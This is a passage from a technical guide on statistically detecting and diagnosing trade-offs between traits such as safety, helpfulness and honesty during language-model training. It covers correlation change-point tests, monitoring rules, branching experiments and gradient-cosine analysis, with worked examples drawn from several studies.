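
Across all these configurations, gains in one trait went with losses in the other. Each model's changes from its original fell close to a single descending line (R² = 0.77). Training on both traits at once gave another point on the same line instead of improving both.

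Safety training largely survived later helpfulness training. Plaut measured this as

persistence = (S→H − H) / (S − H)

where each letter is the safety score after training on safety (S), on helpfulness (H), or on safety and then helpfulness (S→H). For example, if those scores were 2.5 for S, 1.5 for H and 2.34 for S→H, persistence would be 84%, which was the actual average. For helpfulness followed by safety training, the equivalent figure was only 11% or 4%, depending on how strongly DPO held the model near its starting point. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was simply too weak to undo the safety gains, but hasn't ruled it out.

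Every point on the line is a finished model, so the line doesn't show when either trait began to fall within a run. It also isn't necessarily the Pareto front, because GPT-5.1 scored highly on both traits, and so did some behaviour in the training data, such as using tools to find a safe approach before acting. The strong trade-off appeared only among the trained models; safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated among the recorded attempts in the training data, with an R² of 0.01.

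Plaut suggests that joint training may have failed because of DPO itself, a lack of data or a basic conflict between the traits. The selection of training pairs may also have contributed. The study averaged each response's safety and helpfulness scores and kept a pair only if the averages differed by at least 2 points. In Plaut's typical scores, the ideal behaviour gets 3 for both traits, so it averages 3. A total refusal averages 1.5 (3 for safety, 0 for helpfulness), and completing the task unsafely averages 1.5 to 2 (0 or 1 for safety, 3 for helpfulness). Both are less than 2 points below the ideal, so joint training would rarely have compared the ideal behaviour with either habit it was meant to replace. Repeating the joint run with a smaller required gap would test this explanation and provide more training pairs.

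## Testing whether the relationship between two traits has changed

Noise often produces plots of checkpoints in which one trait falls as another rises, so a statistical test helps the developer decide whether the relationship has changed. Most of these tests come from finance, where analysts have thousands of daily prices. A training run may have only 20 to 40 scored checkpoints, so a test of the correlation can easily miss even a large change. Tests that use average scores or individual prompts need far fewer checkpoints.

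### Comparing two windows

The simplest method compares how the changes in two traits correlate in two stretches of the run, called windows. Estimates of a correlation vary less when the true value is near 1 or −1 than when it is near 0. Fisher's transformation makes their variability nearly constant:

F(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

If the windows contain n₁ and n₂ changes,

statistic = (F(r₁) − F(r₂)) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

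Suppose ten changes have a correlation of 0.7 and the next ten have a correlation of −0.2. The transformed values are 0.87 and −0.20, and the standard error is √(2/7) = 0.53, so the statistic is 2.00, just above the usual 5% threshold of 1.96.

The result is significant only if the developer fixed the split beforehand, for example at a planned change of reward model. If the developer searched for the most striking split, the threshold has to be higher. With 20 changes and at least five in each window, there are 11 possible splits. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by 11, which raises the threshold to 2.84. That is a little too strict, because neighbouring splits share most of their data, but 2.00 is still well below the threshold required after such a search.

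The formula also assumes that the changes are independent of each other and normally distributed. Checkpoint noise violates the independence assumption by making successive measured changes correlated, with a correlation of −0.33 in the earlier noisy example. If both traits have this pattern and are otherwise unrelated, the variance of their estimated correlation is about 22% higher than the formula assumes. The statistic of 2.00 then becomes about 1.81, which isn't significant even for a split fixed beforehand.

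The table gives the number of changes needed in each window to detect a break 80% of the time. The last two columns use a Bonferroni correction for testing several pairs of traits.

| Correlation before and after | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0 | 24 | 31 | 50 |
| 0.7 to 0.35 | 65 | 86 | 144 |
| 0.24 to 0 | 270 | 360 | 600 |

The last row shows the effect of noisy scores. With a reliability of 0.34, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.24, and the test needs about 270 changes per window instead of 24.

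A developer who tracks twelve traits has 66 pairs of traits. Testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average, even if no relationship had changed. It is better to choose two or three pairs before the run.

### Searching for an unknown break

*Detecting a change in the correlation coefficient* treats a break at an unknown point in independent, normally distributed pairs. A later test by Wied, Krämer and Dehling also allows successive observations to depend on each other. Galeano and Wied (2012), in *Multiple break detection in the correlation structure of random variables*, give its statistic:

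Q = D × max over j of (j/√T) × |r(first j changes) − r(all T changes)|

The test recalculates the correlation as each change is added and compares it with the correlation for the whole series. The factor j/√T gives less weight to early estimates, which rest on few observations. D adjusts for the variability of the estimates, including any dependence over time. The change in correlation is significant at the 5% level if Q exceeds 1.358.

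Suppose a correlation of 0.7 drops to 0 halfway through a series of 40 changes, so that the correlation for the whole series is 0.35. If D is 1 and there is no noise, Q is (20/√40) × 0.35 = 1.11, which is below the threshold. The series would need about 60 changes for Q to reach it.

Galeano and Wied simulated series of 200 to 4,000 observations. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% when there was no break, but at 200 observations the method could seriously undercount breaks. With short series, it was also better at finding breaks near the middle than near either end, so a trade-off that starts late in training is especially easy to miss.

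To find several breaks, the procedure splits the series where the test statistic is largest and tests each part again. The significance level starts at 5% and tightens to about 2.5% and then 1.7% as more breaks are found. A final step retests each break using only the data between the breaks on either side.

That last step can change the result a lot. In 3,524 daily returns for the S&P 500 index and IBM shares, the first search placed a break in November 2000. The final result instead had breaks in August 1999 and November 2007. The correlation was 0.63 before the 1999 break, 0.58 between the two breaks and 0.78 afterwards. A developer with 40 changes would have far too little data for repeated splitting.

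Wied (2018), in *A Nonparametric Test for a Constant Correlation Matrix*, extends the test to many series at once by adding up the differences over all pairs. It uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples blocks of the data, to estimate how the pairwise correlations vary together. Wied simulated four series whose six correlations all moved by the same amount halfway through. These are the detection rates for independent, normally distributed observations, alongside separate tests of each pair with the Bonferroni–Holm correction:

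| Correlations before and after | Observations | Matrix test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.2 | 200 | 74.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 200 | 16.8% | 20.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 500 | 79.5% | 80.7% |

Neither approach was always better. With 200 observations, the matrix test's false alarm rate rose as high as 17.1%, instead of 5%, when the data had many extreme values and successive observations depended on each other. *Dating multiple change points in the correlation matrix* (Galeano and Wied, 2014) builds on a test of this kind to estimate when several changes occurred.

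With twelve traits, the matrix test requires estimating 2,211 variances and covariances of 66 correlations. Forty changes are too few to estimate them reliably, so it is better to test a few chosen pairs separately.

### Scores whose averages drift

The tests above assume that each series has a constant average and variance. Changes in score usually don't meet this assumption, because models improve quickly at first and more slowly later.

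Suppose two traits each gain an average of 4 points per interval over 20 intervals and then 1 point per interval over the next 20. Their fluctuations around these averages are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The correlation between their changes is zero within each half but 0.53 over the whole series, because the traits slow down together. D is about 1.6, so Q is about 2.7, and the test indicates a break even though the fluctuations were unrelated throughout.

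Dette, Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series*, remove the drift before testing. They wrote their method for the correlation between one series and its own past values, but they state that it also works between two series. For helpfulness and honesty, the developer would:

1. fit a smooth curve to the changes in each trait and subtract it
2. divide what remains by a local estimate of its standard deviation
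3. multiply the two results for each interval
4. compare the running total of these products with the straight line it would follow if the correlation were constant

The test statistic is the largest value of |Sᵢ − (i/n) × Sₙ|, divided by √n, where Sᵢ is the total after i of n intervals. The threshold comes from a bootstrap because no standard table of critical values fits series that drift in different ways.

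Dette and colleagues recommend the method for series of more than 300 observations. With only 40 changes, the fitted curve could easily follow the noise or the break itself. The method also can't handle random walks, so it suits series of changes better than series of levels.

A more basic problem for this use is that the method subtracts the average changes, which contain any steady trade-off. If helpfulness rises and honesty falls by similar amounts at each interval, the remaining fluctuations may still be unrelated, or even positively correlated, throughout. A developer who tests only the fluctuations would miss the trade-off, so the average changes need their own test.

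Dette and colleagues also test whether a correlation has changed by more than a chosen amount, rather than whether it has changed at all. This is useful with very large samples, where a change from 0.30 to 0.28 can be statistically significant but unimportant.

### Correlations that fall because training slows

A correlation can also change because the scores start to vary more or less. Economists ran into this problem when studying financial crises. Correlations between national stock markets often rise in a crisis, and many researchers took this as evidence of "contagion", a change in how markets affect each other.

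Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed that larger market movements raise the correlation between markets even if the link between them stays the same. For the 1987 US crash, the 1994 Mexican peso collapse and the 1997 East Asian crises, ordinary correlations suggested contagion in several countries. When they corrected for variance, almost all of this apparent contagion disappeared.

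The same arithmetic applies to traits. Suppose each change in honesty is half the change in helpfulness plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The changes in helpfulness have a standard deviation of 2 points early in training and 0.5 points later, as learning slows.

early correlation = 1/√(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89

late correlation = 0.25/√(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.45

The correlation halves, but each extra point of helpfulness still goes with an extra half point of honesty. Noise in the scores can have a similar effect, but here the correlation falls even if every score is exact.

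Under this model, the correction is

adjusted r = r / √(1 + δ(1 − r²))

where δ is the proportional change in the variance of helpfulness. The variance falls from 4 to 0.25, so δ is −0.94 and the adjusted late correlation is 0.89 again. A developer can also compare the slopes, the average change in honesty for each point of change in helpfulness. The slope is 0.5 in both periods.

The correction is valid only if changes in helpfulness are unrelated to everything else that affects honesty. In the published version of their paper, Forbes and Rigobon (2002) state that the correction works only under certain assumptions. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia applied a more general test to the October 1997 Hong Kong crisis and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries.

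*Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (Rigobon, 2016) describes how omitted influences and changing variance together produce biases that vary over time. In training, each update can affect both traits directly, and general ability also influences both. The developer should therefore use the adjusted correlation and the slope to check the original result. If the correlation falls but the slope does not, a slowdown in learning is a more likely explanation than a change in the relationship between the traits.

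### Testing the long-run relation

Differencing removes drift but also discards much of the evidence in a slow, steady separation. Cointegration tests use the levels instead. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a fixed level. For two traits, this combination is

residual = honesty − a − b × helpfulness

The developer estimates a and b from the baseline and then adds up the residuals at later checkpoints. Positive and negative residuals tend to cancel if the old relation still holds, but their sum moves steadily away from zero if the relation has changed.

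Suppose honesty rose by half a point for each point of helpfulness during the baseline, but then stays flat while helpfulness continues to rise by 1 point per checkpoint. The residual falls by half a point at each checkpoint, so after five checkpoints the residuals sum to −7.5. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the sum has a standard deviation of 2.5, which puts it three standard deviations below zero. A correlation test would need far more checkpoints to detect the same change.

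This calculation treats a and b as known, but estimates of both from 12 baseline checkpoints have considerable error. A monitoring threshold has to allow for that error and for dependence between successive residuals.

A straight line may also be the wrong model. At the start of training in the toy example, honesty gains 0.76 points per point of helpfulness in the first interval, then 0.68, then 0.52. Both traits are still improving, but a line fitted early would soon overpredict honesty. The alarm would then reflect diminishing returns rather than a trade-off. Forbes and Rigobon make a related objection to cointegration studies of stock markets, arguing that a changed relation over long periods may reflect a gradual change in trade.

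### Estimating the probability of a break

Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability for each possible break instead of a yes-or-no result. The developer starts with a prior probability of a break at each interval, then weighs it by how well the data fit:

P(break at j, given the data) ∝ P(break at j) × fit before j × fit after j

Here "fit" is the probability of the observed changes under the model for that period. A no-break model competes with all the possible breaks.

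Suppose the honesty score normally gains an average of 0.4 points per interval but loses an average of 0.6 after a break, with a standard deviation of 1.4 in both cases. The score then falls by 2 points three times in a row. Each fall is 2.6 times as likely after a break as before one. If the prior probability of a break is 2% per interval, the probability that one has occurred is 37%. If the prior is 10%, it is 79%. In a short run, this probability can depend as much on the prior as on the scores.

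This example also treats successive changes as independent and assumes that the developer knows what happens after a break. A full model of two traits has to estimate two averages, two variances and a correlation both before and after the break. With only a few late checkpoints, the priors on these five numbers will strongly affect the result, so the method is most useful when earlier runs provide realistic ones.

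### Monitoring during the run

A retrospective test uses the complete series after training ends. *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020) distinguishes such testing from monitoring, which aims to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a break. Monitoring can have a planned end or continue indefinitely. Most research on correlation breaks has been retrospective and limited to a few series, according to *Online Window-Limited Change Detection in Correlation Structure* (2025).

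Testing repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer repeats an ordinary 5% test at 20 successive checkpoints, adding new data to the old each time, about 25% of runs where the relationship never changed will produce at least one alarm. If each test uses entirely new data, the figure is 64%.

Wied and Galeano (2012), in *Monitoring correlation change in a sequence of random variables*, control the error rate over the whole monitoring period. Their method compares the correlation in a baseline of m observations with the correlation in the k observations since:

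V = D × (k/√m) × (r since the baseline − r in the baseline)

The test raises an alarm when the size of V exceeds c × (1 + b) × (b/(1 + b))^γ, where b = k/m. The constant c sets the overall false-alarm rate. The developer chooses γ between 0 and 0.5. With a higher γ, the test detects early breaks faster but raises more false alarms, while γ = 0 suits a long run in which the break may come late.

For example, a baseline might contain 24 changes with a correlation of 0.7, followed by a monitoring period of the same length, with γ = 0. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, D is about 1.96 and c is about 1.58. Ignoring noise, V crosses the threshold after eight intervals if the correlation drops to 0 when monitoring begins. If the correlation drops 12 intervals later, detection takes 12 intervals from the drop, because the monitored correlation still includes the intervals before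 it.

*A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) addresses this loss of power by comparing the data before and after every possible break. In simulations, this method often did better than the simpler schemes. But some of the windows before or after a break would contain only a few checkpoints, so the method doesn't remove the need for data.

Wied and Galeano used baselines of 250 to 1,000 observations in their simulations, and false alarms still slightly exceeded the target rate in most cases. With a baseline of 24, the nominal 5% false-alarm rate would be very unreliable. Their method found four breaks in the same S&P 500 and IBM returns, compared with two in the retrospective analysis. The extra breaks might be real, but an alarm during a run is likely to be less certain than a result from the complete series.

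### Stopping after two declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule, which stops training when a held-out score falls at two evaluations in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule is meant to detect over-optimisation of one score, not a change in the relationship between two traits. A developer could apply it to an honesty score while checking separately that helpfulness is still rising.

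The rule was tested in a simulator of a shared computing platform, not on real training runs. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the held-out score rose until 55% to 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, the underlying score rose until the end. The platform evaluated each run after every 15% of its training.

Of the RLHF runs the rule stopped, 98.3% were over-optimising. It caught 99.3% of the over-optimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the over-optimising runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off in both kinds of run.

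More noise made the two-decline rule worse:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Over-optimising runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results depend heavily on the shapes of the score curves that Zhang and colleagues built into the simulator. Simulated healthy scores kept rising, so two declines in a row were rare, but a real score may level off without getting worse. If scores vary only through independent noise, the chance of at least one pair of successive declines is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten. The rule could therefore stop many runs in which honesty had only leveled off.

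Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of curve are idealised and say that a test on real training records is the main validation still missing. They also assume that noise is independent across checkpoints, and expect more false alarms if it isn't.

Waiting for more declines reduces false alarms but takes longer. With evaluations every 15% of training, two declines take another 30% of the run after the best-scoring checkpoint. A rule requiring four declines almost never stopped a run. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the default spacing and less than 1% when evaluating every 30%.

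Two declines justify a closer look. Before stopping the run, the developer should confirm the decline on questions that did not trigger the alarm.

### Using prompts as observations

Each interval between checkpoints gives only one change in the average score but a separate change for every prompt. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) uses these per-prompt changes to study how training on one value affects others.

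They divide 56 specific values into ten groups, such as security, power and hedonism. A language model reads a short scene and a possible action, then gives a judgement on a five-point scale, which they convert into a score for the value. They repeat this after prompting or fine-tuning and subtract the old score from the new one. For each pair of value groups, they correlate these shifts across samples. A positive correlation means that in samples where one value's score rises, the other's tends to rise too.

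They combine the ten-by-ten table of correlations into one number, the normalised Value Alignment Tax:

nVAT = √(sum of all squared correlations) / √10

The formula as printed can't produce the nVAT scores of about 0.09 to 0.16 that Chen and Shen report. It includes the table's diagonal, which contains ten ones because each value's shifts correlate perfectly with themselves, so nVAT is at least √10/√10 = 1.

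Their heatmaps of the correlations leave out the diagonal. If the nVAT calculation does too, an nVAT of 0.12 means that the 90 off-diagonal entries are typically 0.04 in size. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many samples are independent. With 9,002 independent samples, chance would produce correlations of about 0.01. But the test items come from only about 79 scenes, and with 79 independent samples, chance would produce correlations of about 0.11. Resampling whole scenes after breaking any link between the values would show what nVAT to expect from noise.

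Chen and Shen also applied the measure to six checkpoints from each of two training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both runs were meant to reduce the weight the model gave to power. In the DPO run, nVAT rose unevenly from 0.122 to 0.158. In the supervised fine-tuning run, it varied between 0.099 and 0.128 with no clear trend. The bootstrap errors in their prompting experiments were 0.01 to 0.02, so most differences between neighbouring checkpoints are probably too small to interpret.

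nVAT does not directly test for a trade-off because it squares each correlation, which removes the sign. It therefore treats two values that improve together the same as two that move in opposite directions. Chen and Shen intend this because they count any unintended linked movement as a loss of control. A developer looking for a trade-off should keep the signs and report the average change in each trait.

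The approach is still useful for correlations across prompts. Suppose the changes in helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.30 across 800 prompts over one interval, and at 0.15 across another 800 prompts over a later interval. The Fisher statistic is then 3.2, which is strong evidence that the relationship across prompts differs between the two intervals. Ten changes in average scores would be too few to detect such a small difference.

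If both intervals use the same prompts, the developer should resample the prompts, keeping related ones together, instead of using Fisher's formula. As with average scores, the developer should measure the two traits on separate batches of answers.

Using more prompts can show precisely what happened between two checkpoints, but if there are only a few checkpoints, it can't show whether the change was a lasting break or a brief fluctuation. A changed correlation across prompts also doesn't show whether the traits' averages rose or fell, since both averages can rise while every prompt shows a trade-off.

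### A default procedure

For a run with about 40 scored checkpoints, a reasonable default is to watch for falling averages during training and leave the correlation tests until afterwards. The developer:

1. chooses three traits to protect and schedules ten looks, one after every four checkpoints
2. prepares two sets of 1,000 questions for each trait, one for choosing a reference checkpoint and one for testing
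3. uses the first set at each look to find the best earlier scheduled checkpoint for each trait
4. compares the latest checkpoint with that reference on the second set, and raises an alarm if the score has fallen by more than 2.94 standard errors

The threshold gives each of the 30 comparisons a false-alarm rate of 0.05/30, so the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most about 5%. Choosing the reference on one set of questions and testing on another prevents a lucky score from making the reference look too good.

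After an alarm, the developer checks whether the other trait rose over the same period, to distinguish a trade-off from a joint decline. This procedure can't detect decoupling while honesty stays flat, so the developer can also track residuals from the baseline relationship as an early warning. After the run, the developer can examine changes across prompts and compare slopes to help establish whether the relationship changed.

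The expected delay depends on how fast the trait falls. Suppose honesty is steady and then drops by 1 point per checkpoint. With 1,000 paired questions, the standard error of the comparison is about 1 point, and the alarm comes after about five checkpoints on average. If honesty drops by half a point per checkpoint, the alarm takes about eight. In both cases, honesty has fallen 4 or 5 points by the time the alarm comes. Using 4,000 questions shortens the five-checkpoint delay to about three and a half, but shortening it much further would require testing more often.

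If each checkpoint also has a short-lived fluctuation of 1 point, the standard error rises to about 1.7 points and the first delay to about seven checkpoints. The threshold has to be based on this larger error, or false alarms will exceed 5%. Averaging three neighbouring checkpoints at each look removes part of the added delay.

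## Finding out why two traits have separated

A confirmed alarm means that one score has fallen while another has risen. The cause could be a faulty judge, new data, a reward that no longer tracks its trait, or a real conflict between the traits. The developer should first check the explanations that can be tested without retraining the model.

### The order of checks

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
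|---|---|---|
| Score both checkpoints on fresh questions | The fall disappears | The alarm came from chance |
| Rescore the same answers with a second judge | The judges disagree about the change | At least one judge handles the new answers badly |
| Look for scores near their limits | One score has no room to rise | The traits may look decoupled when they are not |
| Read the training log | Data, rewards or settings changed just before the fall | A possible cause to test |
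| Compare individual prompts | Losses and gains fall on the same prompts | One new habit may explain both |
| Branch the run with one thing changed | The fall disappears | That thing contributed to it |

If two judges disagree, people need to read a sample of the answers. Two summaries of the same data can also conflict. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They measured how much more strongly the trained model favoured the better answer in each pair than the original model did. During the harmlessness stage, this margin for helpfulness rose on average from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. More pairs fell below zero than rose above it, but the total increase in margins was larger than the total decrease.

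In the same dataset, with the training order reversed, the share for harmlessness was near its ceiling and barely moved during helpfulness training, from 95.6% to 95.9%, while the average margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9. A developer who plotted only the share would think that harmlessness had stopped improving. A metric can also start at its ceiling, as the conciseness score did in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026). It began at its maximum of 1, so it could only stay level or fall.

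Suppose helpfulness rises on 200 of 500 prompts and honesty falls on 60. If the changes were unrelated, helpfulness would rise on about 24 of the 60 prompts where honesty fell. If it rises on 50 of them, one new habit, such as adding invented details, probably caused both changes, and reading the answers may reveal it. An overlap near 24 would suggest that honesty fell for a reason unrelated to the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because a new training stage left out the data that trained honesty.

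It also helps to check which prompts lost the most. When Bhandari and colleagues used another dataset, HH-RLHF, to train a model on harmlessness after helpfulness, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most, while the least confident quarter hardly changed. They scored fixed answers, so there was no sampling noise. A developer who samples new answers should sort the prompts using one batch of answers and measure the changes on other batches, so that prompts that scored high by luck don't appear to decline.

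### Branching the run

Comparing prompts can suggest a cause, but testing it requires an experiment. The developer loads the last checkpoint before the break, together with the optimiser's state (the running averages that shape each update), and continues training in several copies. One copy keeps every setting, and each of the others changes one thing:

- A different random seed. If honesty no longer falls, the original decline depended partly on chance.
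- The earlier data mix. If honesty holds up, the new data contributed to the fall.
- A different reward model for helpfulness. If honesty holds up and held-out helpfulness still rises, the old reward model was at fault.
- No helpfulness reward. If honesty falls just as much, training for helpfulness did not cause the decline.

Lu and Jiang ran an experiment of the last kind, but started from the base model rather than a later checkpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak and finished at 0.359. With the accuracy reward alone, it fell by 0.059 and finished at 0.535. So a little over half of the fall came from training on the other two objectives, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

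Each branch needs to be run more than once, because small changes can have large effects. In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued training an agent on simulated household tasks from the same checkpoint and optimiser state, using either 32 or 128 responses per update. After five rounds, the success rate was 52.5% with 32 responses and 61.8% with 128. Each setting had only one run, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The runs also differed in their number of updates, because larger batches meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience.

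A branch can also show whether the trade-off was avoidable. Suppose the run branches at 70 for helpfulness and 80 for honesty, and the original run goes on to reach 76 and 74:

- If a branch reaches 77 and 78, it beats the original on both traits, so at least 4 of the 6 lost honesty points were avoidable.
- If a branch reaches 77 and 81, the whole loss was avoidable.
- If no branch beats the original on both traits, the question stays open, because some other change might.

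This proof requires only that the better model exists and that its advantage is larger than the noise, so we don't need to know why it is better. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, gave Llama-3.1-8B safety training with one recipe and varied which attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) the training could change. Training all the heads cut the average score on general abilities from 66.1 to 36.8 and raised the safety score from 67.2 to 90.6. Training only the quarter of heads with the least predicted conflict beat this on both, with 61.3 for general abilities and 92.6 for safety, so most of the lost ability was avoidable.

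Most of the improvement came from changing fewer heads, whichever they were, so it is weak evidence that conflict in the other heads caused the loss. Training a random quarter of the heads gave scores of 57.8 and 94.4, and even training the quarter with the most predicted conflict gave 56.0 and 91.8. On Qwen and Mistral models, training the low-conflict quarter kept more ability but gained less safety than full training, so those results don't prove that the trade-off was avoidable.

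### Measuring the cosine between gradients

Branches are expensive, so it would be useful if gradients could reveal the cause, or even give a warning before the scores fall. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two objectives' gradients:

cosine = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The cosine between two gradients is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point in the same direction. To measure it during training, Bhandari and colleagues stored the gradient of the current objective after an ordinary training step had computed it. They then calculated the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of examples, took the cosine between the two, and restored the stored gradient so that the measurement didn't affect training.

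How negative the cosine must be before a trait gets worse depends on how the developer trains. If updates follow helpfulness alone, any negative cosine lowers honesty, to a first approximation. If they follow the sum of both gradients, honesty falls only when

cosine < −|honesty gradient| / |helpfulness gradient|

In the toy example at the start, this threshold was about −0.55 when honesty peaked. A developer should therefore record the gradients' lengths as well as their cosine. The household-task runs by Yu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains the agent to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. After weighting, the distillation gradient was about 1% as long as the reinforcement learning gradient. A cosine of −0.02 would be enough to make distillation worse, while even exactly opposite gradients would slow reinforcement learning by only about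 1%.

These thresholds apply to plain gradient steps. AdamW, the optimiser that most of these studies use, rescales each parameter's update and adds momentum, so the model may not move along the gradient. A more direct check is the inner product of honesty's gradient with the actual parameter change.

### Does a negative cosine give a warning?

The clearest case of opposed gradients comes from harmful training data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, studied what happens when a customer's fine-tuning data contains harmful requests with compliant answers. They compared the gradient of the customer's task with that of a safety objective:

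| Share of harmful data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the task and safety gradients stayed negative throughout training. The model became steadily less safe under two existing defences that also trained on safety examples. Yi and colleagues kept it safe by removing the part of the task gradient that opposed the safety gradient, which is good evidence that the opposition mattered. But some opposition is normal when one dataset teaches the model to answer requests that the other teaches it to refuse, so the persistent negative cosine was a sign of bad data rather than a sign that the two traits were about to separate.

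In ordinary training, the sign of the cosine between two gradients changes often. The CORD study recorded 2,741 pairs of gradients from an agent learning to shop on a simulated website, and the cosine was negative in 1,322 of them, or 48.2%. A single negative reading is therefore almost uninformative, and the average over many batches is more useful. If readings were independent, the share of negative ones among 100 would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a rise from 48% to 65% would stand out.

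Noise also moves the cosine towards zero, just as it weakens a correlation. In a model with millions of parameters, the random part of one batch's gradient is nearly at right angles to everything else. If noise makes up 90% of the squared length of both gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 will be measured as about −0.05. Larger batches reduce this effect.

Two gradients can have a positive cosine over the whole model and still conflict on some parameters. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, although they pull the second parameter in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that gradients from different wordings of the same tasks had consistently positive cosines but opposite signs on many individual parameters.

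The cosine similarity between two traits' gradients also isn't comparable across training methods. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradients of different tasks share one dominant direction. Under that assumption, supervised fine-tuning keeps the cosine above a positive minimum, while reinforcement learning cancels out the shared direction by comparing each answer with the average for its prompt. The cosine could then drop when training switches from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, even if the traits conflict no more than before.

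Lu and Jiang tested a different signal, similar to the covariance that Shapira and colleagues used to predict changes in behaviour. They measured the covariance between one objective's reward and the weighted total of all the rewards, where a negative value predicts that the objective will get worse. In a test of instruction following, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell as predicted. In the mathematics runs, the covariance was negative on almost no prompts, but accuracy still fell from 0.50 to 0.36 after its peak. The signal missed this large decline because it predicts only the effect of the next small step.

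### Traits that fell while gradients looked orthogonal

Bhandari and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether gradient opposition explains lost traits. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, scoring both after each stage. They used four datasets and trained in both orders on each, for eight runs in total. The table shows what happened to the stage 1 objective during stage 2. "Share" is the percentage of pairs with a positive margin, and 50% means no change from the original model.

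| Stage 1, then stage 2 | Margin | Share | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1 → 55.4 | −0.007 |
| Harmless, helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0 → 61.4 | −0.004 |
| Verbose, coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1 → 80.1 | 0.000 |
| Coherent, verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0 → 57.0 | −0.002 |
| Harmless, helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6 → 95.9 | −0.003 |
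| Helpful, harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3 → 57.4 | +0.028 |
| Instruction following, honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1 → 87.8 | +0.004 |
| Honesty, instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4 → 84.1 | −0.001 |

In the first run, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% while harmlessness improved. In the last two runs, honesty and instruction following improved together in both stages. The cosines were close to zero in all eight, and the largest positive one came from a run where the share fell by almost 10 points. The cosines alone could not have shown which objectives would suffer.

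Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that directly opposed gradients are the main cause. They suggest drift, an imbalance in the strength of the two objectives, or the absence of the earlier data. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, where reasoning and tool use interfered with each other even though their gradients were largely orthogonal.

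A near-zero cosine doesn't rule out opposition. With small steps, a trait's total change is roughly the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times the update. If the trait fell, that sum was probably negative. There are at least three ways a trait can fall while the measured gradients look orthogonal.

Updates that only slightly oppose a trait can still lower it noticeably over many steps. Suppose that honesty's gradient has a length of 10 points per unit of distance and each update has a length of 0.1. At a cosine of −0.007 between them, each step would lower honesty by 0.007 points, and the 281 steps of an HH-RLHF stage would lower it by about 2 points. The true cosine may also be more negative than the measured one because of noise.

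The measured gradient may be the wrong one. The fixed batch may not contain the kinds of prompt on which the model got worse, or AdamW may have moved the model in a different direction from that gradient.

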